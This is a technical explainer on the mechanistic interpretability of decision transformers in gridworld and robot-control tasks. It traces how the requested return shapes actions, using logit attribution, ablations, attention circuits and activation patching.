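Most of the table follows from the rules of the task. An episode earns 0 only if time runs out, so at a target of 0 the agent has to avoid everything that would end the episode. At 0.90 it has to reach the goal, and at −1 it has to crash. The exception is that the agent avoids walls at every target, even though walking into one would be an easy way to earn −1. Its wall avoidance therefore doesn't seem to depend on the return-to-go, but its responses to obstacles and the goal do. Bloom traced these behaviours to different parts of the network.

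The target return above which the agent avoids obstacles is less clear than the table implies. Elsewhere in the same post, Bloom puts it at about 0.2 to 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the agent avoiding obstacles at 0. The threshold may depend on what else is in view.

### MemoryDT

MemoryDT's calibration is similar. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, it behaves differently when asked for success than when asked for failure, but it did not learn how the return depends on the time taken. Bloom's other findings about its behaviour come mostly from playing the game in his app while watching the model's action probabilities. He reports them as observations, without success rates for each layout.

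When MemoryDT chooses its own actions, it follows a fixed routine. With a target return of about 0.9, it walks to the end of the hallway, turns towards the object that matches the instruction, and walks forward. With a target of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object. It assigns a high probability to each action along the route. The only real choice is the turn at the end of the hallway. If the user makes that turn for the model, it then walks forward, even if it preferred the opposite direction one step earlier. A researcher studying how the return-to-go affects the choice of object should therefore examine the prediction just before the turn.

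The routine has one exception, which occurs when the instruction is a key, the key target is on the left and the user requests about 0.9. In this case, the model's probability is spread across different actions at the split. If the user always plays the model's most probable action, the agent turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right a third time and walks to the key. Three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn but take two more steps, which lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856 with a limit of 50 steps.

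With a target of 0, the model turns right in this layout, towards the wrong object, 88% of the time. Bloom takes this as a sign that the model still has the information it needs to tell the losing direction from the winning one, and so doesn't need to look at the instruction again. The 88% alone is weak evidence, since the look-back also begins with a right turn. Stronger evidence is that, with a target of 0, the model also goes to the wrong object in the other layouts, where that sometimes means turning left.

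MemoryDT also behaves more erratically when the target is 0, spreading its probability over many more actions, especially after the user has moved it off the usual route. Some of that probability goes to useless actions such as dropping an object, which never happens with a target of 0.90.

A possible explanation is that most of the failed episodes in the training records came from the agent at temperature 5, where it acts much more randomly than at temperature 1. The records contain 8,000 episodes at temperature 1 and 16,000 at temperature 5. If, for illustration, the agent succeeded 95% of the time at temperature 1 and 40% at temperature 5, it would have failed 400 times at temperature 1 and 9,600 times at temperature 5. By Bayes' rule, an episode with a return of 0 would then have a 96% chance of coming from the more random agent, so a model that predicts the next action in such an episode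 should predict random behaviour.

Odd moves are evidence of the same kind. With the logits from the earlier temperature example, any action other than the most probable one is more than 17 times as likely at temperature 5 as at temperature 1. This fits Bloom's observation that pushing MemoryDT off its best route seems to make it imitate the high-temperature agent. The history can therefore counteract the target return, as in the example of the expert and the novice, so a researcher comparing two targets should keep the earlier moves identical.

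### Simulated robots and an ordering penalty

Researchers disagree about how well larger decision transformers follow the requested return. Chen and colleagues (2021) reported that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tested, and matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) found large gaps between target and achieved returns on D4RL, a public collection of robot-control records that Chen and colleagues had also used. They raised the target in steps of 100 points and ran 30 episodes at each target. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed.

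Yang and Zhang summarise each calibration curve by its root mean squared error, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The table compares the original decision transformer, RADT (Tanaka and colleagues' redesign to strengthen the influence of the return-to-go) and Yang and Zhang's own Q-ALIGN DT. In the dataset names, "medium" means records from a mediocre agent, "replay" means records from that agent's training, and "expert" means an equal mix of mediocre and expert play.

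| Dataset | Decision transformer | RADT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 30.93 | 50.15 | 17.80 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 29.22 | 25.23 | 12.36 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 19.79 | 17.55 | 1.24 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.38 | 6.49 | 10.10 |
| Walker medium-replay | 18.67 | 14.27 | 6.39 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 21.39 | 18.58 | 9.01 |

Tanaka and colleagues reported that RADT cut the average error by 54.9% on their robot-control tasks. In Yang and Zhang's test, RADT did worse than the original design on one HalfCheetah dataset and better on most others, so the results seem to depend heavily on the dataset and test procedure.

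The range of targets may explain part of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. The decision transformer's best score on the HalfCheetah medium dataset is 42.6. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 42.6 whatever the target would have an error of 29.8. A model that matched every target up to 42.6 and then levelled off would still have an error of 25.1. The measured error, 29.22, is closer to that of the unresponsive model, but the errors of the two hypothetical models are so similar that the curve itself is much more informative. Q-ALIGN DT looks very good on this dataset by the same calculation. Its best score is 65.3, and a model that matched every target up to that point would have an error of 11.8, compared with the 12.36 that Yang and Zhang measured.

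Q-ALIGN DT uses a critic during training, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) after taking action a in situation s. For each record, the training procedure runs the decision transformer twice, once with the recorded returns-to-go and once with all of them shifted by the same random amount. It then checks whether the higher target produced the action with the higher estimated value. If the order is wrong, it adds a penalty proportional to

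|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)|

where a is the original action and a′ is the action after the shift. If raising the target lowers the estimated value from 300 to 280, this quantity is 20. If the value rises to 310, there is no penalty.

The penalty enforces only the order of the actions. A model that ignored the target would choose the same action twice and incur no penalty, so the response to the target has to come from other parts of the training, such as the prediction of recorded actions, which the method keeps. Yang and Zhang also train the critic on actions that the model selects for raised targets, and they add a small convolution layer to the inputs of the attention heads. Removing that layer barely changed the best scores but raised the average error on the medium datasets from 9.19 to 14.22, so the ordering penalty doesn't account for the whole improvement.

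The resulting model makes HalfCheetah run faster when given a higher target, which makes physical sense because the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. For circuit analysis, this gives a clearer contrast between targets than an unresponsive model would. But training with a critic may have given the model different circuits from those of a decision transformer trained only on records.

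Pei and colleagues use a critic when the agent runs. Their model proposes actions for several target returns near the requested one, and the agent takes the action whose value the critic estimates to be closest to the request. This reduced the calibration error on tasks where they had removed many high-return records. An explanation of the agent's behaviour has to cover the critic and the selection step as well as the network that proposes the actions.

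### Targets above anything in the data

If no recorded episode earned as much as the user requests, P(R | s) is 0 and Bayes' formula becomes 0/0, so the records don't determine an action and the agent's choice depends on how the network extrapolates. In a model without normalisation, such as Bloom's first one, the return-to-go embedding keeps growing with the target, so the later parts of the network receive vectors unlike any in training. The original design normalises its embeddings, so those for very large targets are nearly identical and raising the target further has almost no effect.

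Chen and colleagues cite the Atari game Seaquest as successful extrapolation because they could set targets above the largest return in the data. The model scored only 2.5 there, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so it had plenty of room to improve on poor play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, in general, return conditioning cannot combine the good parts of different episodes into a better one, even with unlimited data. Yang and Zhang prove that with their ordering penalty, a model given a very high target chooses the action with the highest estimated value, but the proof assumes the data cover every possible action.

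The gridworld experiments mostly avoid this problem. Bloom's high target for both models was 0.90. For MemoryDT, this is slightly above the best possible return of 0.892, but close enough that the model behaves as it would for a target that means success.

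## Tracing obstacle avoidance through a one-layer decision transformer

Bloom's obstacle-avoiding model walks to the goal when the requested return is 0.90 and into an obstacle when it is −1. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), he tried to find out which parts of the network produce this difference. The model has a single layer, with two attention heads (Head 0 and Head 1) and an MLP, and it chooses each action from only two tokens, the return-to-go and the current observation. Bloom measured how much each part contributes to the choice of action, removed the parts one at a time, and then examined the weights of the head that mattered most for obstacles.

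### The preference direction

The model outputs one logit each for moving forward, turning left and turning right. A logit has no meaning alone, because adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the probability of moving forward is 79% whether the logits are 3, 1 and 1 or 8, 6 and 6. Bloom therefore studied the difference between two logits.

The last linear map in the network contains one vector for each action, and an action's logit is the dot product of its vector with the residual stream. If x is the residual stream at the observation token after the last layer, then

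logit(forward) − logit(right) = u_forward · x − u_right · x = (u_forward − u_right) · x

The vector d = u_forward − u_right is the preference direction. When d · x is positive, the model assigns a higher probability to moving forward than to turning right, and the ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(d · x). A value of 2 makes moving forward about 7.4 times as likely as turning right, and a value of −2 inverts that ratio.

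The direction d, forward minus right, leaves out the logit for turning left, so it can't fully describe a choice among three actions. Bloom found that the left and right logits rise and fall together in this model, so d mostly measures whether the agent will advance or turn. On a task where it matters which way the agent turns, a researcher would use left minus right.

### Splitting the preference into parts

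The residual stream at the observation token is a sum of four vectors, apart from constant bias terms:

x = e + h_0 + h_1 + m

Here e is the embedding of the observation, including the vector for the time step, h_0 and h_1 are the outputs of the two heads, and m is the output of the MLP layer. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

d · x = d · e + d · h_0 + d · h_1 + d · m

This calculation is called logit attribution. Each term is the direct contribution of one part to the preference for moving forward, and the four terms add up exactly to the logit difference.

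The embedding and the heads split further. The embedding is a sum over the 147 numbers in the agent's view, each multiplied by its own learned vector. A head's output has one part for each token it can read:

h = A_R × W_O W_V x_R + A_O × W_O W_V x_O

where x_R and x_O are the vectors at the return and observation tokens, and A_R and A_O are the attention weights.

Elhage and colleagues used an expansion like this to describe one-layer transformers without MLPs. The direct path from the embedding to the logits can only express rules of the form "after B comes C". An attention head adds rules of the form "after A, then later B, comes C", which they call skip-trigrams. Bloom describes his model in similar terms, where A is the return-to-go, B is a feature of the view, such as an obstacle ahead, and C is the action.

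The split is exact only because Bloom removed LayerNorm. In models that keep LayerNorm, researchers usually treat its scaling factor as a constant, which can introduce large errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured these errors in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they compared the usual attribution with how much the correct word's logit actually changed when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the actual effect. The difference fell to zero after they fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed scale in place of LayerNorm.

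Even without LayerNorm, the attribution is exact only for the last step, from each component's output to the logits. The MLP computes its output from the other parts:

m = W_out f(W_in (e + h_0 + h_1))

where f is a nonlinear function. A head can therefore affect the preference twice, once directly and once by changing what the MLP adds, and only the direct effect appears in the head's own term. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023) deals with this by splitting the path from a head to the logits at the nonlinearity. One matrix describes how a token that the head reads changes the inputs of the MLP's neurons, and a second describes how the neurons' outputs change the logits. (The equation for the whole layer in that post leaves out the heads' direct contribution, which the equation for x above includes.)

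### Removing one part at a time

Bloom looked for the relevant parts by playing the game in his app and watching the contributions change, but he found ablation a much quicker way to establish what each part does. He replaced the output of Head 0, Head 1 or the MLP with its average, and got similar results when he replaced it with zero.

| Part removed | Target return | Situation | What the agent then does |
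|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Goal directly below it | Enters the goal |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Obstacle ahead | Walks into the obstacle |
| MLP | −1 | Goal directly to its right | Enters the goal |

According to Bloom, each head discourages an action at some targets but doesn't encourage it at others. Head 0 stops the agent from entering the goal when the target is −1 or 0, but doesn't push it towards the goal when the target is positive. Head 1 keeps the agent away from obstacles when the target is 0 or more, but doesn't push it into them at −1.

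Removing a head also changed the MLP's contribution. With the goal below the agent and a target of −1, Head 0 and the MLP both reduce the preference for moving forward. When Bloom removed Head 0, the MLP reduced it less. The MLP amplified Head 1's effect in the same way. To use invented values, suppose the embedding contributes 1.4 to the preference for moving forward, Head 0 contributes −0.8, Head 1 contributes 0.1 and the MLP contributes −1.0. The total is −0.3, so the agent favors turning. If removing Head 0 shrinks the MLP's contribution to −0.3, the total becomes 1.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.2 and the agent moves forward. Removing Head 0 therefore raises the total by 1.5, although logit attribution assigned the head an effect of only 0.8.

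The encoding of the view may explain why different parts of the network keep the agent out of the goal depending on where it comes from. A goal square that the agent can enter from above or from the left must be in the bottom-right corner of the room. An agent facing the goal from above has the room's right wall on its left, while an agent facing it from the left has the bottom wall on its right. These two views are mirror images, but the model has separate weights for every position in the view, so it has to learn each case separately. The model may also have had more practice with the approach from above, because agents going clockwise around the room arrive that way, and the recorded agents probably went clockwise most of the time.

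The result for the MLP is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Only the heads can carry the return-to-go to the observation token, and the MLP acts on that token alone. If the MLP blocks the goal at a target of −1 and allows it at 0.9, it must get the target from one of the heads. That head could determine what the MLP does even if its own attribution is close to zero, because its output might have almost no component along the preference direction. Removing the heads one at a time could also fail to reveal this dependence if both carry the target. In the summary, Bloom doesn't identify which part of the model keeps the agent from entering the goal from the left at a target of 0.

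The agent still avoided walls and moved towards the goal after the ablations because these behaviours come mostly from the observation embedding. Bloom found that both heads and the MLP contributed to its habit of following walls clockwise.

### What the observation embedding does alone

The square directly ahead has the clearest effect on the embedding's contribution. The model receives an object number and a colour number for this square. Bloom took the vector that the model had learned for each number and computed its dot product with the preference direction. He got 0.27 for the object number and −0.742 for the colour number, so the square ahead contributes

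0.27 × (object number) − 0.742 × (colour number)

to the preference for moving forward. The numbers come from Minigrid's own lists. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, for example, the colours green, blue and grey are 1, 2 and 5. The obstacles are blue balls, the walls are grey and the goal is green.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Calculation | Contribution |
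|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 − 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.484 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.742 | 1.42 |

Compared with an empty square, a wall lowers the contribution by 3.44, which by itself would divide the odds of moving forward rather than turning right by about 31. The goal raises it by 1.15, which would multiply the odds by about 3. An obstacle lowers it by only 0.13, which would reduce the odds by about an eighth. The embedding therefore makes the agent much less likely to walk into a wall and more likely to step onto the goal, but an obstacle has almost the same effect as empty floor. This fits the ablations, in which wall avoidance survived and obstacle avoidance depended on Head 1. It also helps explain why the agent avoids walls even when the user sets the return-to-go to −1, since that input has no effect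 on this path.

Bloom blames the dense encoding for the weak response to obstacles. An obstacle has object number 6 and the goal has 8, so a change to the weights that makes the goal's object number more attractive by 1 makes an obstacle's more attractive by 0.75. Learning to avoid obstacles by their object number makes the goal less attractive by an even larger amount. Bloom thinks this is why early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles.

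The encoding made the problem harder but not impossible, because the colour number can separate obstacles from the goal. If a is the weight on the object number and b is the weight on the colour number, an obstacle is less attractive than an empty square when 6a + 2b < a, and the goal is more attractive than an empty square when 8a + b > a. For positive a, both hold when b is between −7a and −2.5a. The model's b is about −2.75a, only just inside this range. With b = −5a, the embedding would have discouraged walking into obstacles by 1.35 and favoured the goal by 0.54, both relative to an empty square.

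A second possible reason is that the model should avoid obstacles only at some targets, but the embedding's direct contribution is the same at every target. A strong fixed bias away from obstacles would interfere when the user asks for −1. This reason isn't conclusive either, because the model does have a fixed bias toward the goal, which other parts cancel at low targets.

The calculation covers one of 49 squares. Bloom calls it back-of-the-envelope and notes that many other squares also contribute to the preference for moving forward. Some of them may help the model distinguish walled regions from open floor.

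### The obstacle circuit

When the way ahead is clear and nothing else intervenes, the observation embedding favours moving forward. To avoid an obstacle when the target return is high, the model has to overcome this bias, and Bloom traced how Head 1 does so.

The first part of the mechanism is the return-to-go embedding. Bloom found that its dot product with the preference direction is about 1.13 and described the projection as almost one to one. Leaving aside the constant part of the embedding, a target of 0.9 gives a push towards moving forward of 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02. (For right minus left the dot product is only −0.16, so the return-to-go has little effect on which way the agent turns.)

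The QK circuit of Head 1 determines how much the head attends to the return token, and so how strong this push is. The query comes from the observation and the key from the return-to-go. Multiplying out the weight matrices between them gives one number for every entry in the view, which shows whether that entry raises or lowers attention to the return token. Bloom plotted these numbers as a map of the agent's view and found that Head 1 attends less to the return token when the square directly ahead is not empty. Since the two attention weights add up to 1, the head then attends more to the observation.

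Bloom plotted the OV circuit in the same way and found that, when the head attends to the observation, a high object number directly ahead lowers the logit for moving forward. An obstacle, which has object number 6, therefore reduces the return-to-go's contribution to the head's output and also causes the head to lower the logit for moving forward.

The next table gives an example with a target of 0.9. It uses Bloom's value of 1.13 and assumes the head passes the push on unchanged. The attention weights and the effects of reading the observation (0 for an empty square and −1.5 for an obstacle) are invented.

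| | Empty square ahead | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to return token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attention to observation token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Contribution from reading the return | 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.92 | 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.10 |
| Contribution from reading the observation | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × (−1.5) = −1.35 |
| Total from Head 1 | 0.92 | −1.25 |

The obstacle changes the head's contribution by 2.17, of which 0.82 comes from losing the head's push towards moving forward and 1.35 from the head pushing against it. The MLP then amplifies the result, which Bloom says helps the heads overcome the embedding's push.

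The goal has an even higher object number than an obstacle, so this OV circuit also lowers the logit for moving forward when it reads the goal. The agent still enters the goal at a target of 0.9, so other contributions must outweigh this one. The 1.42 from the observation embedding is an obvious candidate.

The assumption that the head passes on the push unchanged is important. Bloom's figure of 1.13 describes the return-to-go embedding before the head has transformed it. The amount that reaches the action is

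A_R × d · (W_O W_V x_R)

and the matrices W_O W_V could enlarge the push, shrink it or reverse it. Bloom doesn't give this number, so the first part of his account is less well supported than the two maps.

The account also doesn't explain why the agent stops avoiding obstacles at a target of −1. If the return-to-go's push is proportional to the target, it becomes −1.13 and works against moving forward. With the invented value of −1.5 for reading an obstacle, Head 1 would contribute between −1.13 and −1.5 however it divided its attention, so it would still keep the agent away from obstacles, as it does at 0.9. The real agent walks into them, so the constant part of the embedding, the head's transformation or the MLP must change the result. Bloom presents the circuit only as an explanation of obstacle avoidance at positive targets.

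A commenter on the post asked whether the model at a target of −1 behaves like the model at 1 with an added bias towards turning left. Bloom answered that its behaviour is characteristically different. The agent's behaviour around obstacles supports his answer, because a constant bias towards turning would make it less likely to walk into them.

### Weaknesses of the analysis

Bloom calls the work a proof of concept and doesn't consider the evidence rigorous. The ablations are the strongest evidence because they show that changing the network changes the agent's behaviour. However, he illustrates each one with example situations and doesn't report how often the behaviour changes over many episodes. Someone who chooses situations while playing can easily miss cases where the agent still avoids the obstacle without Head 1. Bloom acknowledges that counterexamples might not stand out with his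 approach, and that none of his methods would have detected strange behaviour in rare situations. He published the app partly so that other people could look for such cases.

The ablations show that obstacle avoidance at 0.9 depends on Head 1, but not that it depends on the head moving its attention away from the return token. To test this with activation patching, a researcher could run the model twice at the same target, once with an obstacle ahead and once with an empty square, and copy only Head 1's attention weights from the second run into the first. In the invented example, this would give 0.9 × 1.02 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.77 instead of −1.25, and the agent would probably walk into the obstacle. If it still turned, the attention shift could not be the main cause.

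Bloom mentions activation patching as an extension of the project, and he lists causal scrubbing as future work in the documentation for his code library, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis about a circuit by replacing activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should barely change. Bloom also planned to compare the input directions of individual MLP neurons with the directions in which the heads write. Callum McDougall, who helped run the training programme where Bloom began the project, suggested this comparison, which could identify the neurons that amplify the heads.

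Bloom also chose training settings that favoured an interpretable model, which partly explains the clear division of labour. Training several networks from different random starting weights would show whether one head always handles obstacle avoidance or did so only in this network.

### Would larger models divide up the work as cleanly?

A commenter who already expected learned behaviours to depend on context was surprised that the ablations separated them so clearly. Bloom replied that he was surprised too, and that he saw no strong reason to expect the same result in larger models. He said he would be more interested in measuring the effect precisely if it also appeared with a harder task, a bigger network and a longer context.

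Later work on language tasks has found a similarly clean division in another tiny model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer networks without LayerNorm or MLPs on sequences in which two names appear and one of them is then repeated. The model has to output the name that appears only once. A network with one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5, while a network with two heads always chose correctly. One head mostly wrote the sum of the two names and the other mostly wrote the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name:

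(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The split was imperfect because the second head's output also had a component along the sum. It also depended on the inputs. When Adhikari trained the same network without information about each name's position, both heads learned similar attention patterns and accuracy fell to about 70%.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a much more complicated circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, with several classes of heads working in sequence. Adhikari argues that training on many tasks may make circuits more complex than any one task requires, and that training on a single narrow task can reveal simpler ones. Bloom's model had the same advantage because it learned one task in one room. But Adhikari's task has only 60 possible sequences, and the model saw all of them in every training step, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would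 handle new inputs.

Evidence from larger language models supports Bloom's caution. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied four versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each attention head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, then tuned these numbers to make the model do well on a task, with a small penalty that favoured switching heads off. A head that stayed on despite the penalty counted as helpful. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points.

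On a set of syntax tasks, 0.7% to 1.5% of heads, depending on the model, were helpful in all ten runs, while 68% to 73% were helpful in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The helpful heads varied less on mathematical reasoning, where 18% to 38% of heads were helpful in every run. If other heads can do its work, removing a head may have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the behaviour.

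These models are far larger than any gridworld decision transformer, and they learned from general text. MemoryDT is a closer comparison, with three layers, 24 heads and LayerNorm. Bloom introduced it in May 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, where he reported that he had not yet found any circuits in it that he understood well.

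## Following the requested return through the network

In the one-layer model from *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, the requested return can reach the action only through a head at the observation token that reads the return token next to it. MemoryDT has three layers and a context of nine time steps, each with its own return token, and information from any of these can pass through other tokens on its way to the action. Researchers have occasionally traced this flow by changing the return and measuring the effect, but more often they have relied on attention maps, which show how much weight each token gives to each earlier one.

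### From nine return tokens to one action

At the end of the hallway, MemoryDT predicts its turn from S9, the observation token of the ninth time step in its context. The return tokens are R1 to R9 and the earlier action tokens are A1 to A8. An attention head can copy the return to S9 directly from a return token. The return can also reach S9 indirectly, even if no head there attends to a return token. For example, a first-layer head can copy it from R7 to A7, and a second-layer head can then copy it from A7 to S9.

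The number of such routes grows quickly with depth and context. If we count routes only by which token holds the information after each layer, 1,215 lead from the nine return tokens to S9. Three start at R9, next to S9, and 351 start at R1. Each time the information moves between tokens, it can also go through any of eight heads. By comparison, Bloom's first model has one route and two heads.

The return can also change which tokens the heads attend to. An attention score can depend on the return if either the query or the key contains information about it. In the first layer, S9 has not yet received any information about the return, so only its scores for return tokens can depend on it. If those scores rise, all the other tokens lose weight in the same proportion. From the second layer on, the return can redirect attention from one observation to another.

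In the Memory task, all nine return tokens contain the same number and differ only in their time-step vectors. If a head spreads its attention evenly over them, changing one token in an experiment produces only a ninth of the full effect, so the token looks unimportant. Bloom lists this redundancy as one reason to consider other kinds of sequence model.

### What changes inside MemoryDT

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom compares the attention map of one first-layer head at target returns of 0.90 and 0. At 0.90, the observation and action tokens attend to S5, the starting view that contains the instruction, and not to the return tokens. The action tokens also seem to attend to earlier actions, which Bloom suspects could help the model memorise routes or work out which agent it is imitating. When he changes every return token to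 0, the observation tokens still attend to S5, but all the later return and action tokens attend to the return token R7.

Bloom says he has theories about this change but doesn't give them. One possible explanation starts from how the return tokens enter the first layer:

x_i = RTG × v + c + t_i

Here v is the learned return vector, c is a constant vector and t_i is the vector for time step i. Only t_i differs between the nine tokens, so it must be the source of any preference for R7 over its neighbours. At a target of 0, the term RTG × v disappears, and layer normalisation may then enlarge what remains, including t_i. That would make the return tokens easier to tell apart at 0 than at 0.90, and one of them could stand out, but nobody has tested this explanation.

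The model predicts its action from an observation token, and in this head's attention map the observation tokens don't attend to R7. Anything the head reads from R7 can therefore affect the next turn only if a later layer carries it to S9. The other seven heads in the first layer may read return tokens directly, but Bloom shows the comparison for only one head.

Bloom's patching experiment measures effects on the action. He used the layout in which the instruction is a key and the key target is on the left, with the agent about to turn. He changed all the return tokens at once. His score for a patch is

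(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the left logit minus the right logit. A score of 1 means that the patch restores the clean run's preference, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

| Run | Left logit minus right logit | Target Bloom gives | Target that fits his other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (clean) | −0.066 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Instruction changed to a ball | −8.275 | 0 | 0.90 |
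| All return tokens changed | −5.096 | 0.90 | 0 |

Bloom's targets seem to be reversed. A difference of −0.066 makes the two turns almost equally likely, yet he also reports that the model turns right 88% of the time in this layout when the target is 0. Near-equal odds match his description of the model at 0.90. The second row also supports a reversal, since right is the correct turn when the instruction is a ball. If the targets are reversed, the return patches copied activations from a run aimed at success into a run aimed at failure.

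When Bloom changed the instruction, the information moved straight from S5 to S9. The effect of the return built up over several components, and patching the output of the MLP in layer 1 (the middle layer, since he numbers them from 0) then recovered 0.87 of it. This moved the logit difference from −5.096 to about −0.72. Patching the output of the next MLP, the last in the network, recovered nothing. Bloom called this weird, suspected a mistake and left it unexplained.

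The two results are compatible if Bloom patched the output of each MLP separately. The middle MLP may write a preference for left or right into the residual stream, where the final linear map can read it directly. Patching only the last MLP's output leaves the middle MLP's output corrupted, so a score of 0 means only that the last MLP's contribution hardly differs between the runs. If he had patched the whole residual stream, a score of 0 after the last layer would be a mistake, because that patch restores everything the action depends on.

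Finding no effect in the last MLP is still surprising. Bloom compared each neuron's output weights with the action vectors and found that more neurons align with left, right and forward in later layers. The last MLP should therefore be able to influence the turn, and it may respond to the return only in combination with the middle MLP.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* proposes a test for detecting such a combination. A researcher would swap the last MLP's output and measure the effect twice, once with the middle MLP's output held at its value from the clean run and once with it held at its value from the corrupted run. If the two effects differ, the MLPs interact. The paper compared patching one place with patching two in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the interaction predicted from the connection was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when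 both places were patched. Interactions can also be small. For one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of that effect's typical size in the median run.

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return-to-go. The return enters the network as a multiple of a fixed vector, so the ranges would have to come from a nonlinear part, such as a neuron that switches on only when the return exceeds 0.5. This would fit the model's calibration, which separates success from failure but not fast success from slow. The claim is unconfirmed without the measurements, but a researcher could test it by raising all the return tokens from 0 to 0.9 in small steps, with the history fixed, and plotting each neuron's activation.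 Ranges would appear as flat stretches with sudden jumps between them.

### Are the older return tokens redundant?

MemoryDT attends to R7 although R9 contains the same number. Wang and colleagues based the Decoupled DT (2026) on the argument that older returns-to-go are redundant even when the numbers differ, because a series of them contains the same information as the latest one plus the past rewards. For example, the series 3, 2, 2 can be reconstructed from the latest value, 2, and the past rewards, 1 and 0. The older values can therefore help only if knowing the past rewards helps.

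Whether past rewards help depends on what the agent already knows. When an agent can't see its whole situation, the best it can have is a belief state, which assigns a probability b(s) to each situation s. After action a and observation o, the new probability of situation s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′, a) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

No reward appears in this formula. In the standard theory, the belief state contains everything the history can contribute to choosing the best action. Past rewards then add nothing, and neither do the older returns-to-go:

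P(a | all returns-to-go, history) = P(a | latest return-to-go, history)

The history here means past observations and actions, and the argument assumes that rewards add no information about the situation beyond it. This assumption fails in a simple game with two levers. In each episode, one lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull, the other always gives 0, and the observation never changes. Suppose an agent has pulled the left lever once, has one pull left, and has a return-to-go of 1.

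| First return-to-go | Reward from the left lever | Latest return-to-go | Best second pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |

A model that receives only the latest return-to-go can't distinguish the two rows, while an ordinary decision transformer can.

There is another gap in the argument, because it concerns the best action and a decision transformer learns to predict the recorded one. The recorded action also depends on which demonstrator was acting, and past rewards might help the model work that out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that demonstrator z produced the record is proportional to

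P(z) × P(recorded actions | z) × P(recorded rewards | situations, actions)

If the recorded observations and actions determine the rewards, the last factor doesn't depend on z and cancels, so mixing demonstrators doesn't by itself break the redundancy argument. The argument fails if a demonstrator knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose half of the lever episodes come from an expert who can see which lever is rewarded and half from a novice who guesses. After a pull that earned a reward of 1, the probability that the expert made it is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3. It is 0 after a pull that earned nothing, and 1/2 if the reward isn't known. Past rewards therefore help to predict the next action.

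MemoryDT's training data also mix two demonstrators, but its older return tokens are exact copies of the latest one, so they add no information about which agent was acting. But the fact that the copies are identical doesn't determine which one a trained network reads, as the attention to R7 shows.

### Removing the old returns

In the Decoupled DT, the latest return-to-go enters only after the transformer, where it rescales and shifts the final vector x:

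(1 + γ(RTG)) × normalised x + β(RTG)

The functions γ and β are linear, and a small network then predicts the action. Wang and colleagues also trained a variant that keeps the original design but masks every return token except the latest. The table gives scores on robot-control tasks, where an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Decision transformer | Old returns masked | Decoupled DT |
|---|---|---|---|
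| Hopper medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking tests redundancy more directly. It barely changed the scores, with differences between −0.7 and +1.5, so the old returns don't seem to supply much useful information or do much damage on these tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the redundancy impairs the decision transformer, but most of the improvement appeared only when they also changed how the latest return enters the network, and nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium. The masked variant may also leak the old values, which could reach the latest observation through earlier observation tokens if those tokens could still attend to their own returns.

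Wang and colleagues also tested mixed demonstrators, using records of the puzzle game 2048 from a random agent and an expert. All three designs scored 0.93, where 1 means winning every game, well above the roughly 60% that Paster and colleagues had measured for a decision transformer on the game. The equal scores can't be used to test the assumption about rewards, because the only reward comes for making a 128 tile. The return-to-go stays constant until then, so the older values repeat the current one, as in the Memory task.

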